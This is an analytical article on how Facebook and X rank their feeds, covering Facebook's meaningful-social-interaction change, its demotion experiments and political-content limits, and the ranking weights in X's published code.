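By Facebook's own measures, the change worked at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day. A research note from November 2019 described it as beneficial for most metrics throughout 2018, including revenue. Accounts differ on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, and Meta (2023) said in written answers to US senators that it fell by 50 million hours a day. But according to Metz,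 the November 2019 note lists time spent looking at the News Feed as having increased. Both may be right, because people could have spent longer in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or the figures may cover different periods.

The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer helped increase sessions (visits to the app) and that better ranking of public content would do more. The team was thus judging MSI by whether it brought people back to the app, which suggests that MSI was a proxy metric and that visits were closer to the ultimate goal.

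Other measures had already got worse. Repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative. In April 2019 an internal report described complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

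None of this evidence isolates the algorithm's effect. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted it back, the political parties were explaining their own conduct, and the study of comments found only a correlation. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Still, several groups with different interests independently reported a similar incentive, and Facebook's data scientists took it seriously enough to warn of unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

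The three tests before launch would probably have missed such an effect even if it was large. If 1% of users have the new ranking, a publisher that switches to angrier posts gains reach among that 1% and may lose it among the other 99%, so it has little reason to switch. Once everyone has the new ranking, the incentive applies to the publisher's whole audience. The treatment and control groups also see posts by the same publishers, so if a publisher does change what it posts, both groups are affected and comparing them shows little. Facebook could have detected the change by following what publishers posted over time, but it would have been hard to separate the ranking's effect from the effects of elections and other news.

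### Downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists later concentrated on one part of the ranking, which they called downstream MSI. When a person reshares a post, their friends may comment on it or reshare it again, and so may the friends' friends. Facebook predicted how much of this activity a post would cause as it passed down the chain, and ranked the post higher for the first viewer if the prediction was high. In a simplified form,

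value = expected direct MSI + P(reshare) × expected MSI further down the chain

Suppose a friend's holiday photo has an expected direct value of 2 points for a viewer, a 1% chance of being reshared, and 20 points of further activity if the viewer reshares it. Its total is 2.2. An inflammatory political post has a direct value of 1 point, a 5% chance of being reshared, and 100 points of further activity if it is, for a total of 6. The viewer would be more likely to interact with the photo, but the political post ranks first because of how other people might react to it.

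Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Early tests then showed that reducing the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

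Extending the change to all posts proved harder. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented several proposals for doing so to Zuckerberg. She wrote in an April 2020 memo about the meeting that he was open to testing a broader change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz do not report how large a drop in MSI he would have considered material, or how much the narrower change had reduced it. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that, for political content, put less emphasis on the predicted chance of a comment or share. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics such as politics the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

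### The "Big Levers" experiment

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, shows how employees planned to compare such fixes in countries at risk of violence. It has a March date but no year, and it refers to the civic and health change as an existing launch, so it is probably from 2020 or later. The plan was to test three changes for a month:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
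- demoting posts two or more reshares away from the original
- removing the downstream MSI prediction for all posts, not only civic and health ones

The test was to cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the US, with 3% spread over three test conditions and 1% as a control group.

All three changes are "content-agnostic", meaning they depend on how a post spreads, not what it contains. This mattered because Facebook often lacked the means to recognise harmful posts in these countries. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, a report on the Facebook Papers, Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, and no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia. The employees who planned the experiment also thought a general limit on virality would be easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

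They intended to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content", along with MSI and sessions, which the note calls core growth metrics. The note sets no limit for any of these measures, so if removing downstream MSI had reduced inflammatory posts by 10% and sessions by 0.2%, the plan alone would not have determined whether to make the change. The note also gives no results.

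The employees wanted to know which change, or combination of changes, worked best, but if each of the three conditions tested one change, no group would have received a combination. The test may also have understated what a limit on resharing would do if it applied to a whole country. Limiting resharing for 1% of users can hardly stop a rumour that everyone else is free to pass on, so people in a test group would still have seen posts that had spread among the 96% of users outside the experiment.

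### Turning ranking off

In February 2018, within weeks of announcing the MSI change, Facebook almost entirely switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of its users, or about a million people. The journalist Kantrowitz (2021) made the test public in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, published in his newsletter Big Technology, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes his account at length. Engagement dropped significantly. Users in the test hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and Facebook earned more revenue.

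A blog's repost of Kantrowitz's article, *Facebook News Feed Only Showing a Few Posts 2018* (2022), adds that MSI fell by 20% and that the number of sessions was trending down when the researcher wrote the report, while the test was still running. It also reports that measures of harmful content rose sharply, even though Facebook had left the first, safety-related stage of ranking in place.

Advertising revenue can rise while visits fall, but perhaps not for long. If, hypothetically, switching ranking off made people see 10% more advertisements per visit but reduced visits by 1% a week, the extra revenue would be gone after ten weeks, when visits would be down by almost 10%. Techdirt also cautions that annoyed users might eventually leave. The experiment suggests that Facebook was not choosing its ranking by short-term advertising revenue, since the unranked feed brought in more of it. The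 result is consistent with Facebook caring about revenue over several years and treating visits as a better guide to it.

A later experiment found a different effect on time spent. During the 2020 US election, outside researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed. Raw Story's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* reports that those users spent less time on the platforms, and Fortune (2023) reports that the change had no measurable effect on polarisation. One possible explanation for the different results is that the 2018 group scrolled more at first and would have lost interest later, but the two experiments also differed in date and design.

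Haugen told Congress that if Facebook were legally responsible for its ranking decisions, it would give up engagement-based ranking. Social Media Today cited the 2018 test as evidence that this might make the feed worse. But the test removed much more than the preference for engagement, including the steps that pushed down posts from unfollowed pages. Facebook normally demoted these posts heavily because users complained about them. A fairer test of Haugen's proposal would keep the demotions and replace likes, comments and shares in the scoring formula with something else, such as predicted answers to a survey.

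Some employees also had doubts about ranking. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" In it, an employee said that usage drops immediately wherever ranking is off, but argued that ranking weakens friendships because people can add friends they care little about and rarely see their posts. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

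### What Meta says Feed aims at

Facebook has changed how it words the objective of ranking. In April 2018, three months after the MSI announcement, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, described the purpose of ranking in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* as putting the most relevant posts at the top. Three years later, Facebook (2021) called the overarching objective "the most long-term value for people". Its engineers described a weighted sum of predictions of actions such as likes, comments and shares, and said they used surveys to learn which actions people considered meaningful and worth their time.

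Meta's current description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that the system orders posts by what a person will find most valuable and relevant. It also says that the prediction models help select content "you're most likely to engage with", but it does not explain how Meta relates likely engagement to value and relevance. The system covers posts from friends, groups and pages that a person follows, while other systems handle suggested posts and advertisements.

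A longer, undated page by Meta comes closer to an explanation. It says that Feed has over 100 prediction models, that each prediction is only a potential indicator of value, and that Meta combines them because none is sufficient alone. It lists the models in groups, starting with those that tend to matter most often. The first group includes models that predict how likely someone is to "meaningfully interact" with a post by some combination of commenting, liking, sharing and viewing. It also covers how many further comments or replies the post will get if that person comments on it or shares it, which resembles downstream MSI. The second group includes the chance that the person will find the post worth their time, which Meta estimates from surveys.

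Meta therefore discloses more on these pages about its scoring formula than about its launches. It says that it predicts whether a person will share a post, but it doesn't say how much a candidate model may reduce sessions before Meta rejects it.

### Does screening on engagement maximise engagement?

Hao argues that Facebook built its models to maximise engagement and that everything the company did followed from Zuckerberg's desire for growth. The launch routine that Gade described supports only the weaker conclusion that Facebook screened models for engagement, rejecting candidates that lowered it too much. Facebook could then choose among the remaining candidates for any reason, whereas maximising engagement would have meant launching whichever one raised it most.

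A screen can still push engagement up. If five candidates would change it by −2%, −1%, 0%, +1% and +2%, their average effect is zero, but if the company rejects only the worst one, the average of the remaining four is +0.5%. Over hundreds of launches, the feed would become more engaging even if nobody looked for the most engaging version. Engagement can also fall. If most proposals were safety measures that each reduced engagement by 0.1%, and the screen allowed a loss of up to 0.2% per launch, a hundred of them could pass and together reduce engagement by almost 10%.

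The direction therefore depends on what employees propose, and Hao's reporting on this is more damaging to Facebook than the engagement test is. She writes that in 2021 pay incentives were still tied to engagement and growth, and that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance. A former researcher told her his team had repeatedly found that models maximising engagement increased polarisation. In 2018 an internal task force on polarisation described some of its proposals as "antigrowth", and most of them did not go ahead. Facebook disputed the Wall Street Journal's original report on the task force.

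Facebook also made decisions that a company maximising every form of engagement would not have made. It accepted a drop in time spent in 2018, removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts in 2020, and stopped counting angry reactions later that year. "Engagement" is also too vague to be an objective, because its components can move in opposite directions. The MSI launch raised comments and daily users but reduced time spent, and the unranked feed increased scrolling but reduced visits and MSI. The evidence better fits a narrower description, that from 2018 to 2020 Facebook was fairly willing to lose time spent, protected visits and MSI, and acted against harmful content mainly where this reduced visits and MSI only slightly. Even this description rests on a few leaked decisions, which may not be typical.

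In its 2023 answers to senators, Meta denied that ranking aims for any set amount of time spent on Facebook. It said that many changes go through an Integrity Review before launch, in which staff from several functions assess how people might abuse them. It also said it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes raised both engagement and problematic content. Tristan Harris, a critic of the industry, had testified that Facebook set its teams' goals by sessions and by growth in seven-day active users, and Senator Chris Coons asked Meta whether this was correct. Meta neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that its evaluation of employees was holistic and did not depend on any single metric.

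Coons also asked who decides when a top-line goal conflicts with a safety metric. Meta answered that safety was an important part of building the best app over the long term, but did not name a person or a rule for deciding. Facebook had already faced such a conflict by late 2020, when a model that demoted posts users considered "bad for the world" also reduced how often people opened the app, according to The Information.

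## Facebook: demoting posts that users called bad for the world

In November 2020, Facebook employees shared the findings from a set of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. A model estimated how likely users were to say that a post was bad for the world, and Facebook demoted posts with high estimates. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) relied on an internal summary to describe the experiments in their New York Times article, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. They don't say how many users took part or how large the effects were.

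### The survey and the classifier

Facebook first surveyed users on whether posts from their own feeds were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. An internal analysis found this pattern especially among the top 1–2% of posts by reach, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. Facebook's ranking may have spread such posts because people engaged with them, but widely seen posts also reach people outside their usual audience, who may judge them more harshly.

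Survey answers also depend on the question. People can enjoy a post and still think it is bad for the world, and several workshop participants had often seen significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey let Facebook demote misinformation while citing users' opinions instead of its own.

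Users can rate only a tiny fraction of posts, so the team trained a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to predict their answers for the rest. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between such predictions and actual survey answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Facebook's classifier may have been better, but with one that weak, a strong demotion would also affect many posts that users had no objection to.

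### A strong demotion and a mild one

In early tests, Facebook demoted the posts that the classifier picked out, and users saw fewer objectionable posts. They also opened Facebook less often, which reduced the number of sessions, a metric that executives watched closely. The internal summary called the results good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

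The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the strong demotion had, but sessions and time spent did not drop in the test, and Facebook approved the change.

A demotion can cover more posts and still have less effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 posts would each get 100 views. Users would call 40 of the classifier's 50 most suspect posts bad for the world, and 60 of the next 150.

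| | Strong demotion | Mild demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Posts demoted | 50 | 200 |
| Cut in each demoted post's views | 80% | 15% |
| Views removed in total | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Views removed from posts users would call bad | 3,200 | 1,500 |

The mild demotion affects four times as many posts but removes less than half as many views of bad ones.

In both experiments, the team tried to reduce the same kind of post and gave the classifier the same task. Facebook ruled out the stronger treatment based on the launch test, which used sessions as a guardrail. Someone who knew only what the classifier predicted could not have told which treatment Facebook would launch.

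Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise a metric:

- topline goals for a team or the whole company, such as daily users
- team goals that the company measures over 6–12 months against a holdout
- launch metrics, from experiments that typically last one or two weeks
- the predictions in the scoring formula

Users' "bad for the world" judgments entered Facebook's ranking at the lowest of these levels, but Facebook decided what to launch based on sessions. It could therefore truthfully have said that it ranked posts partly by whether users thought them good for the world, even though it chose its ranking to protect visits.

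The mild demotion may still have reduced visits slightly. A test just big enough to detect the drop from the strong demotion could easily have missed a drop half that size.

### News-quality scores and the reported vetoes

In the same month, Facebook temporarily made a much more visible change. Days after the US presidential election, employees told Mark Zuckerberg that misinformation about the vote was going viral. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", or N.E.Q., a secret score that Facebook assigned to each news publisher based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally played a minor role in the feed. Zuckerberg agreed to the proposal, according to three people who knew about the decision.

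Employees said that large publishers such as CNN, NPR and the New York Times, which broke the story, became much more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million US desktop users, which found that the change reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on their traffic from one month to the next.

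Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", although its effect on time spent was unclear. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity division, replied that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent". John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said that Facebook would study the experiments even if it rolled them back. Facebook had raised the weight because of an emergency that it had spent months preparing for, and Roose and colleagues report no metric that explains why it should lower the weight again.

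Roose and colleagues also describe two projects that Facebook's policy staff blocked or limited, according to people familiar with the discussions. One was "correct the record", which would have told users they had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend it to other subjects. Policy executives reportedly vetoed the idea because they feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared false stories from right-wing sites.

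The other was a classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that stay within the rules on hate speech but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it to demote posts in groups but not on pages, reportedly because the policy team found that a wider launch would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

Rosen disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than hoped and that Facebook had chosen other ways to limit misinformation. He argued that applying the hate-bait classifier to pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments and let hostile users bury a page by spamming it with abuse. He denied that Facebook had shelved either project for political reasons or to avoid losing usage. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making authority and that Facebook never made a change to the feed solely because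 of its effect on time spent.

Anyone can leave a comment, so Rosen's point about spam is a good reason for caution whatever the policy team's motives were. It doesn't rule out a political motive, and we can't tell from the public evidence which reason was decisive. Osborne's statement is compatible with the internal summary of the "bad for the world" tests, because the summary concerns sessions, not time spent, and a metric can block a launch without being the only thing the company considers.

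### Less politics in the feed

Facebook was limiting political content before it announced any tests. Gizmodo describes an internal document from August 2020 about such a policy, already in effect, and the public relations department's influence over it. In February 2021, a month after the attack on the US Capitol, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and then the US. The tests exempted content from official government agencies and Covid-19 information from health authorities. The company said it would judge the tests by surveying people about their experience.

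By August 2021, the tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts also gave more weight to predicted negative feedback. By May 2022, people in the tests reported seeing less content they did not find valuable. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained for a January 2023 article describe a larger change. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes Facebook staff as writing that they had removed "all weight" for predicted comments and shares on such posts. According to Techdirt, this reduced use of Facebook, but the company considered the loss worthwhile.

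Removing the weight reorders political posts among themselves and also lowers them relative to other posts. Suppose a political post earns 1 point for its predicted survey answer and 3 for predicted comments and shares, while a holiday photo earns 1.5 and 1. The political post leads by 4 points to 2.5. If only political posts lose their points for comments and shares, it drops to 1 and the photo ranks first. A calm political post with 1.4 points from the survey and 1.2 from comments and shares also falls behind the photo, although users value the two almost equally. An internal presentation raised a similar concern, that Facebook was probably also suppressing content people wanted. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and their main complaints were about divisiveness and misinformation.

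In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board went further. The opening of the Journal's article, reprinted by Election Law Blog, says they were tired of accusations of bias and censorship and chose the most drastic of several options, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*, the company tested this in the US and Canada and planned a wider launch for the summer of 2022.

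The change reduced views of what Facebook called "high quality news publishers", including CNN and Fox News, more than views of outlets that users trusted less. The Examiner reports a drop of 40–60% for traditional news outlets. Complaints about misinformation increased, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool declined, and users disliked the change. The share of US users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed at around 60%. An internal analysis concluded that the approach would reach its goal only at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended it by late June 2022.

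Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company had tested various approaches and adopted changes that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want" (The Washington Times, 2023). Politics made up under 3% of views in the feed, down from 6% around the 2020 election, according to Social Media Today's account of the Journal's documents.

In its political tests, as with "bad for the world", Facebook tried a severe demotion, measured its drawbacks and launched a milder version. It kept the milder version even though people used Facebook less, which suggests that a loss of use did not always stop a launch. The reported reasons against the severe version included complaints about misinformation and users' dislike of it. That version came from Zuckerberg and the board, not from a team whose proposed change had succeeded in an experiment.

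Facebook added further restrictions in April 2023, when it began taking steps to stop the feed from showing several political posts in a row and said that survey answers would count for more. Meta reversed course in January 2025. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* lists the return of "civic content" among the changes announced. The Daily Beast's *Mark Zuckerberg Scrapped Meta Policy After Knee Surgery Post Failed* summarises a Journal report that traces the new policy to Zuckerberg's anger over a post that got little engagement. He had written about his knee surgery in November 2023, when Facebook was holding back health content. One such post is a weak explanation for so broad a change, which the Daily Beast also links to Zuckerberg's efforts to build ties with the incoming Trump administration.

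### Reactions to news from 2016 to 2025

Talaga and colleagues, working outside the company, estimated how visible news was on Facebook from 2016 to early 2025. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations and 7.9 billion reactions to them, and treated reactions as a stand-in for visibility. They then used a statistical method to divide those years into periods with different levels or trends in reactions.

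| Period | Average reactions per news post | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | US election, first political-content tests |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Wider tests |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Drastic demotion ends, milder change goes worldwide |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | Further changes in April 2023 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | News ban in Canada from August 2023 |
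| April to December 2024 | 633 | US election |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Meta ends the restrictions |

Reactions to the news organisations' posts fell by 78% from the 2020 election period to their lowest point. The organisations had not cut back their posting. A general decline in Facebook use is an unlikely explanation, because reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, rose over the same years.

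The timing fits Meta's announcements less well. Talaga and colleagues link the spring 2022 drop to the expansion that Meta announced on 24 May and the worldwide launch in July, but they date the drop to between mid-March and 22 May, before either. The unannounced demotion of sensitive topics, which Meta was testing in the US in the first half of 2022, may fit the timing better. Yet reactions did not recover when that test ended in June, so the milder change probably kept them down. The recovery at the end of 2024 is also hard to attribute to the new policy alone. It is estimated to have started between the US election and the week after Meta's announcement, and news posts had drawn more reactions around earlier elections too.

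The study and the Journal's documents seem to conflict on which publishers lost most. Talaga and colleagues find that low-quality outlets were hit especially hard, while Facebook's researchers saw high-quality publishers lose more. The study measures reactions over several years and uses quality ratings from outside groups, whereas Facebook's researchers measured views during one test and compared publishers by how much users trusted them. Both findings could be correct, but a company could reach opposite conclusions about the policy depending on which measure it used.

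### Do quality signals pay off later?

Facebook rejected a strong demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world" because people opened the app less often during a test. If the demotion would have led people to open the app more often a year later, rejecting it was a mistake even for a company that cared only about visits.

Two cases in Cunningham and colleagues' paper suggest that this can happen. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the scoring formula that push down clickbait and similar content. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a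 holdout group. After a two-week test, YouTube would probably have rejected the change, and Facebook would probably have dropped its quality terms.

The lesson from clickbait may not carry over to posts that people call bad for the world. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, so they may plausibly tire of the app eventually. But people can want to read an angry political post even if they think it is bad for the world. Neglected models in the holdout may also explain part of the two-year result.

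Evidence on predicted survey answers, the kind of signal Facebook used in 2020, is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others had not and that the result depended on the question's wording. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the point. They have better evidence that such signals improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A model that predicted dislikes from signals such as clicks on the "X" in a post's corner reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

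It is hard to judge launches directly by how satisfied people are, because large ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400 survey answers in each group, and an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. Data on sessions is much easier to collect, since the app records every user's sessions. A Facebook document from 2020 described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

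Outside researchers have since compared five alternative rankers with the platforms' own ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change feeds on desktop computers, and ran the test with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranker promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible sources. On average, the five rankers slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, but participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

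Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough for people's behaviour to settle, and they describe the results as compatible with an engagement-driven business. That is a fair reading for X, but for someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, losing 0.37 minutes is a drop of about 1.2%, many times the size of effects that platforms routinely test for. Launch reviewers who wanted to protect time spent would probably reject these rankers on Facebook.

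## Twitter and X: what published ranking code does and does not reveal

Outsiders know about Facebook's launch decisions mainly from leaks, but Twitter published part of the code that ranks its For You feed in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk renamed it X that July, and X released much more code in 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) calls X the only major social network to have published elements of its algorithm. The August 2026 release includes the weights in the scoring formula but contains much less information about how X arrived at them.

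### What each release contained

The 2023 code uses a funnel much like Instagram's. *Reference & Glossary*, an independent analysis by ernests, reports that a "light ranker" with about 20 inputs cut millions of posts to a few thousand. A "heavy ranker" with about 6,000 inputs then predicted how the user would respond to each remaining post.

Twitter said it was not releasing "training data or model weights", according to an announcement quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai, 2023). Model weights are the parameters that a neural network learns in training. Twitter did publish the weights in its scoring formula, in a text file about the heavy ranker.

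That file soon changed. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, an early analysis from New York University, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a revised figure of 13.5. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, platforms adjust such weights often, so the list would stay useful only if Twitter kept it up to date. The main code did not show the live weights. It contained only placeholders, each set to 0.0 with an allowed range from −10,000 to 10,000, according to ernests' *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Staff could change the live values without deploying new code.

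PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new algorithm and to publish it again every four weeks with notes for developers. The new system's two main parts are Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix finds posts from other accounts and ranks the posts from both sources, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. According to the project's introduction, copied in GitHub's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a model by Musk's AI company xAI.

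helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, counted 19 predicted actions in the new repository but found no numerical weights. In that respect it disclosed less than the 2023 release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretense of transparency. A larger update in May added the code that places advertisements, along with parts of the systems that detect spam and rule-breaking, according to the notes in GitHub's *x algorithm*.

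X published the weights again on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X also published the code it uses to train and run Phoenix, whereas earlier releases had contained mainly a demonstration version.

| | March 2023 | January and May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | Design of the heavy ranker | Demonstration version of Phoenix | Code that trains and runs Phoenix |
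| Predicted actions | 10 | 19 | About 60 |
| Weights in the scoring formula | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filters and hand-written rules | Some | Some, with more in May | Many, including most visibility rules |
| Trained parameters of the live model | No | No | No |

Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could exploit them. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, lists other omissions: the advertising auction, the store of who follows whom, and several cut-off values that X replaced with 9.99. None of these accounts mentions any record of X's experiments or launch decisions in the published files.

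### One post under the 2023 weights

X no longer uses this formula or its revised 2023 weights, but the weights still show how a rare action can dominate a score. The probabilities below are invented. The weight for replies that the author responds to comes from Social Media Today, the weight for reports comes from helloai, and the other weights come from Landian News.

| Action | Weight in 2023 | Predicted chance | Contribution to the score |
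|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 | 0.2% | 0.024 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | 0.4% | 0.300 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Total | | | 0.457 |

The user is more than twelve times as likely to like this post as to have an exchange with its author, yet the exchange adds twelve times as much to the score and makes up about two-thirds of the total. Doubling the chance of a like would raise the score by only 5%, while raising the chance of an exchange from 0.4% to 0.6% would raise it by a third. If the predicted chance of a report rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, the score would drop by almost three-quarters, to 0.125.

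Small errors in predicting the rarest actions therefore matter a great deal. These actions are also the hardest to predict, because the training data contains few examples of them. An author who habitually answers replies benefits too, once the model has learned the habit.

According to Twitter's notes on the heavy ranker, staff originally chose the weights so that each action would contribute about equally on average, which gives rare actions large weights. The 150-fold difference between the weights for an exchange and a like therefore doesn't show that Twitter considered an exchange 150 times as valuable. Twitter also wrote that it had since adjusted the weights periodically to improve "platform metrics", but it didn't name those metrics in the notes.

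### The August 2026 formula

A like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1. According to Antipov, a reply or quote now has a weight of 5, following the author 4, and copying the post's link 20. The negative weights are −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting them and −234 for a report.

Soon after the release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights apply to predictions about what the viewer will do, not to likes or reports the post has already received. X also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would average 0.234 for every 0.5 from the like term, or less than half the size.

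The drop in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 doesn't show that replies now count for less either, because a different model makes the predictions and may typically predict more replies.

One change does alter what the formula rewards. The 2023 formula apparently left out viewing time, which the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed, arguing that people can't help staring at trashy posts they would never share. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through by an unnamed author who used AI to read the code. If the model's output is in plain seconds, ten predicted seconds of viewing add 0.04 points, which is more than a 5% chance of a like adds.

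Hand-written rules then adjust the total. The introduction to the repository claims that X has eliminated all hand-engineered features (inputs to the model that people design) and most heuristics, but plenty of rules remain:

- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. The same applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- When one author has several posts in the running, each further post counts for less. The multiplier for the post after k others by the same author is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, which gives 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and so on towards 25%.
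- X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place.
- A final step spreads out posts that resemble each other.

A separate set of rules can hide a post altogether. Posts from accounts the user does not follow face 26 additional checks. One filter, for Brazil's 2026 elections, includes a comment quoting the relevant law. Readers can still disagree about what the code does. Antipov reports that X removes posts older than 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the age limit depends on where a post comes from.

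The published numbers also vary between users. Antipov notes that some settings for promoting small authors depend on the user's experimental group. The code can also withhold a fixed percentage of post-viewer pairs for experiments, although X sets this to zero by default.

### A weight that X changed in July

The clearest example of a deliberate change is the "small tweak" that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced in July 2026 to make posts more visible to mutual followers, people who follow each other. He said X had noticed the data was "missing from the algo", so people's friends appeared less often in their replies, as 9to5Mac reports.

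In the August code, the tweak adds 15 to the reply weight when a mutual writes an original post, raising it from 5 to 20. A post with a 3% predicted chance of a reply gains 0.45 points, while one with a 0.1% chance gains only 0.015. The change therefore helps mutuals' posts that seem likely to draw replies, but does very little for a mutual's photo that people would enjoy without replying.

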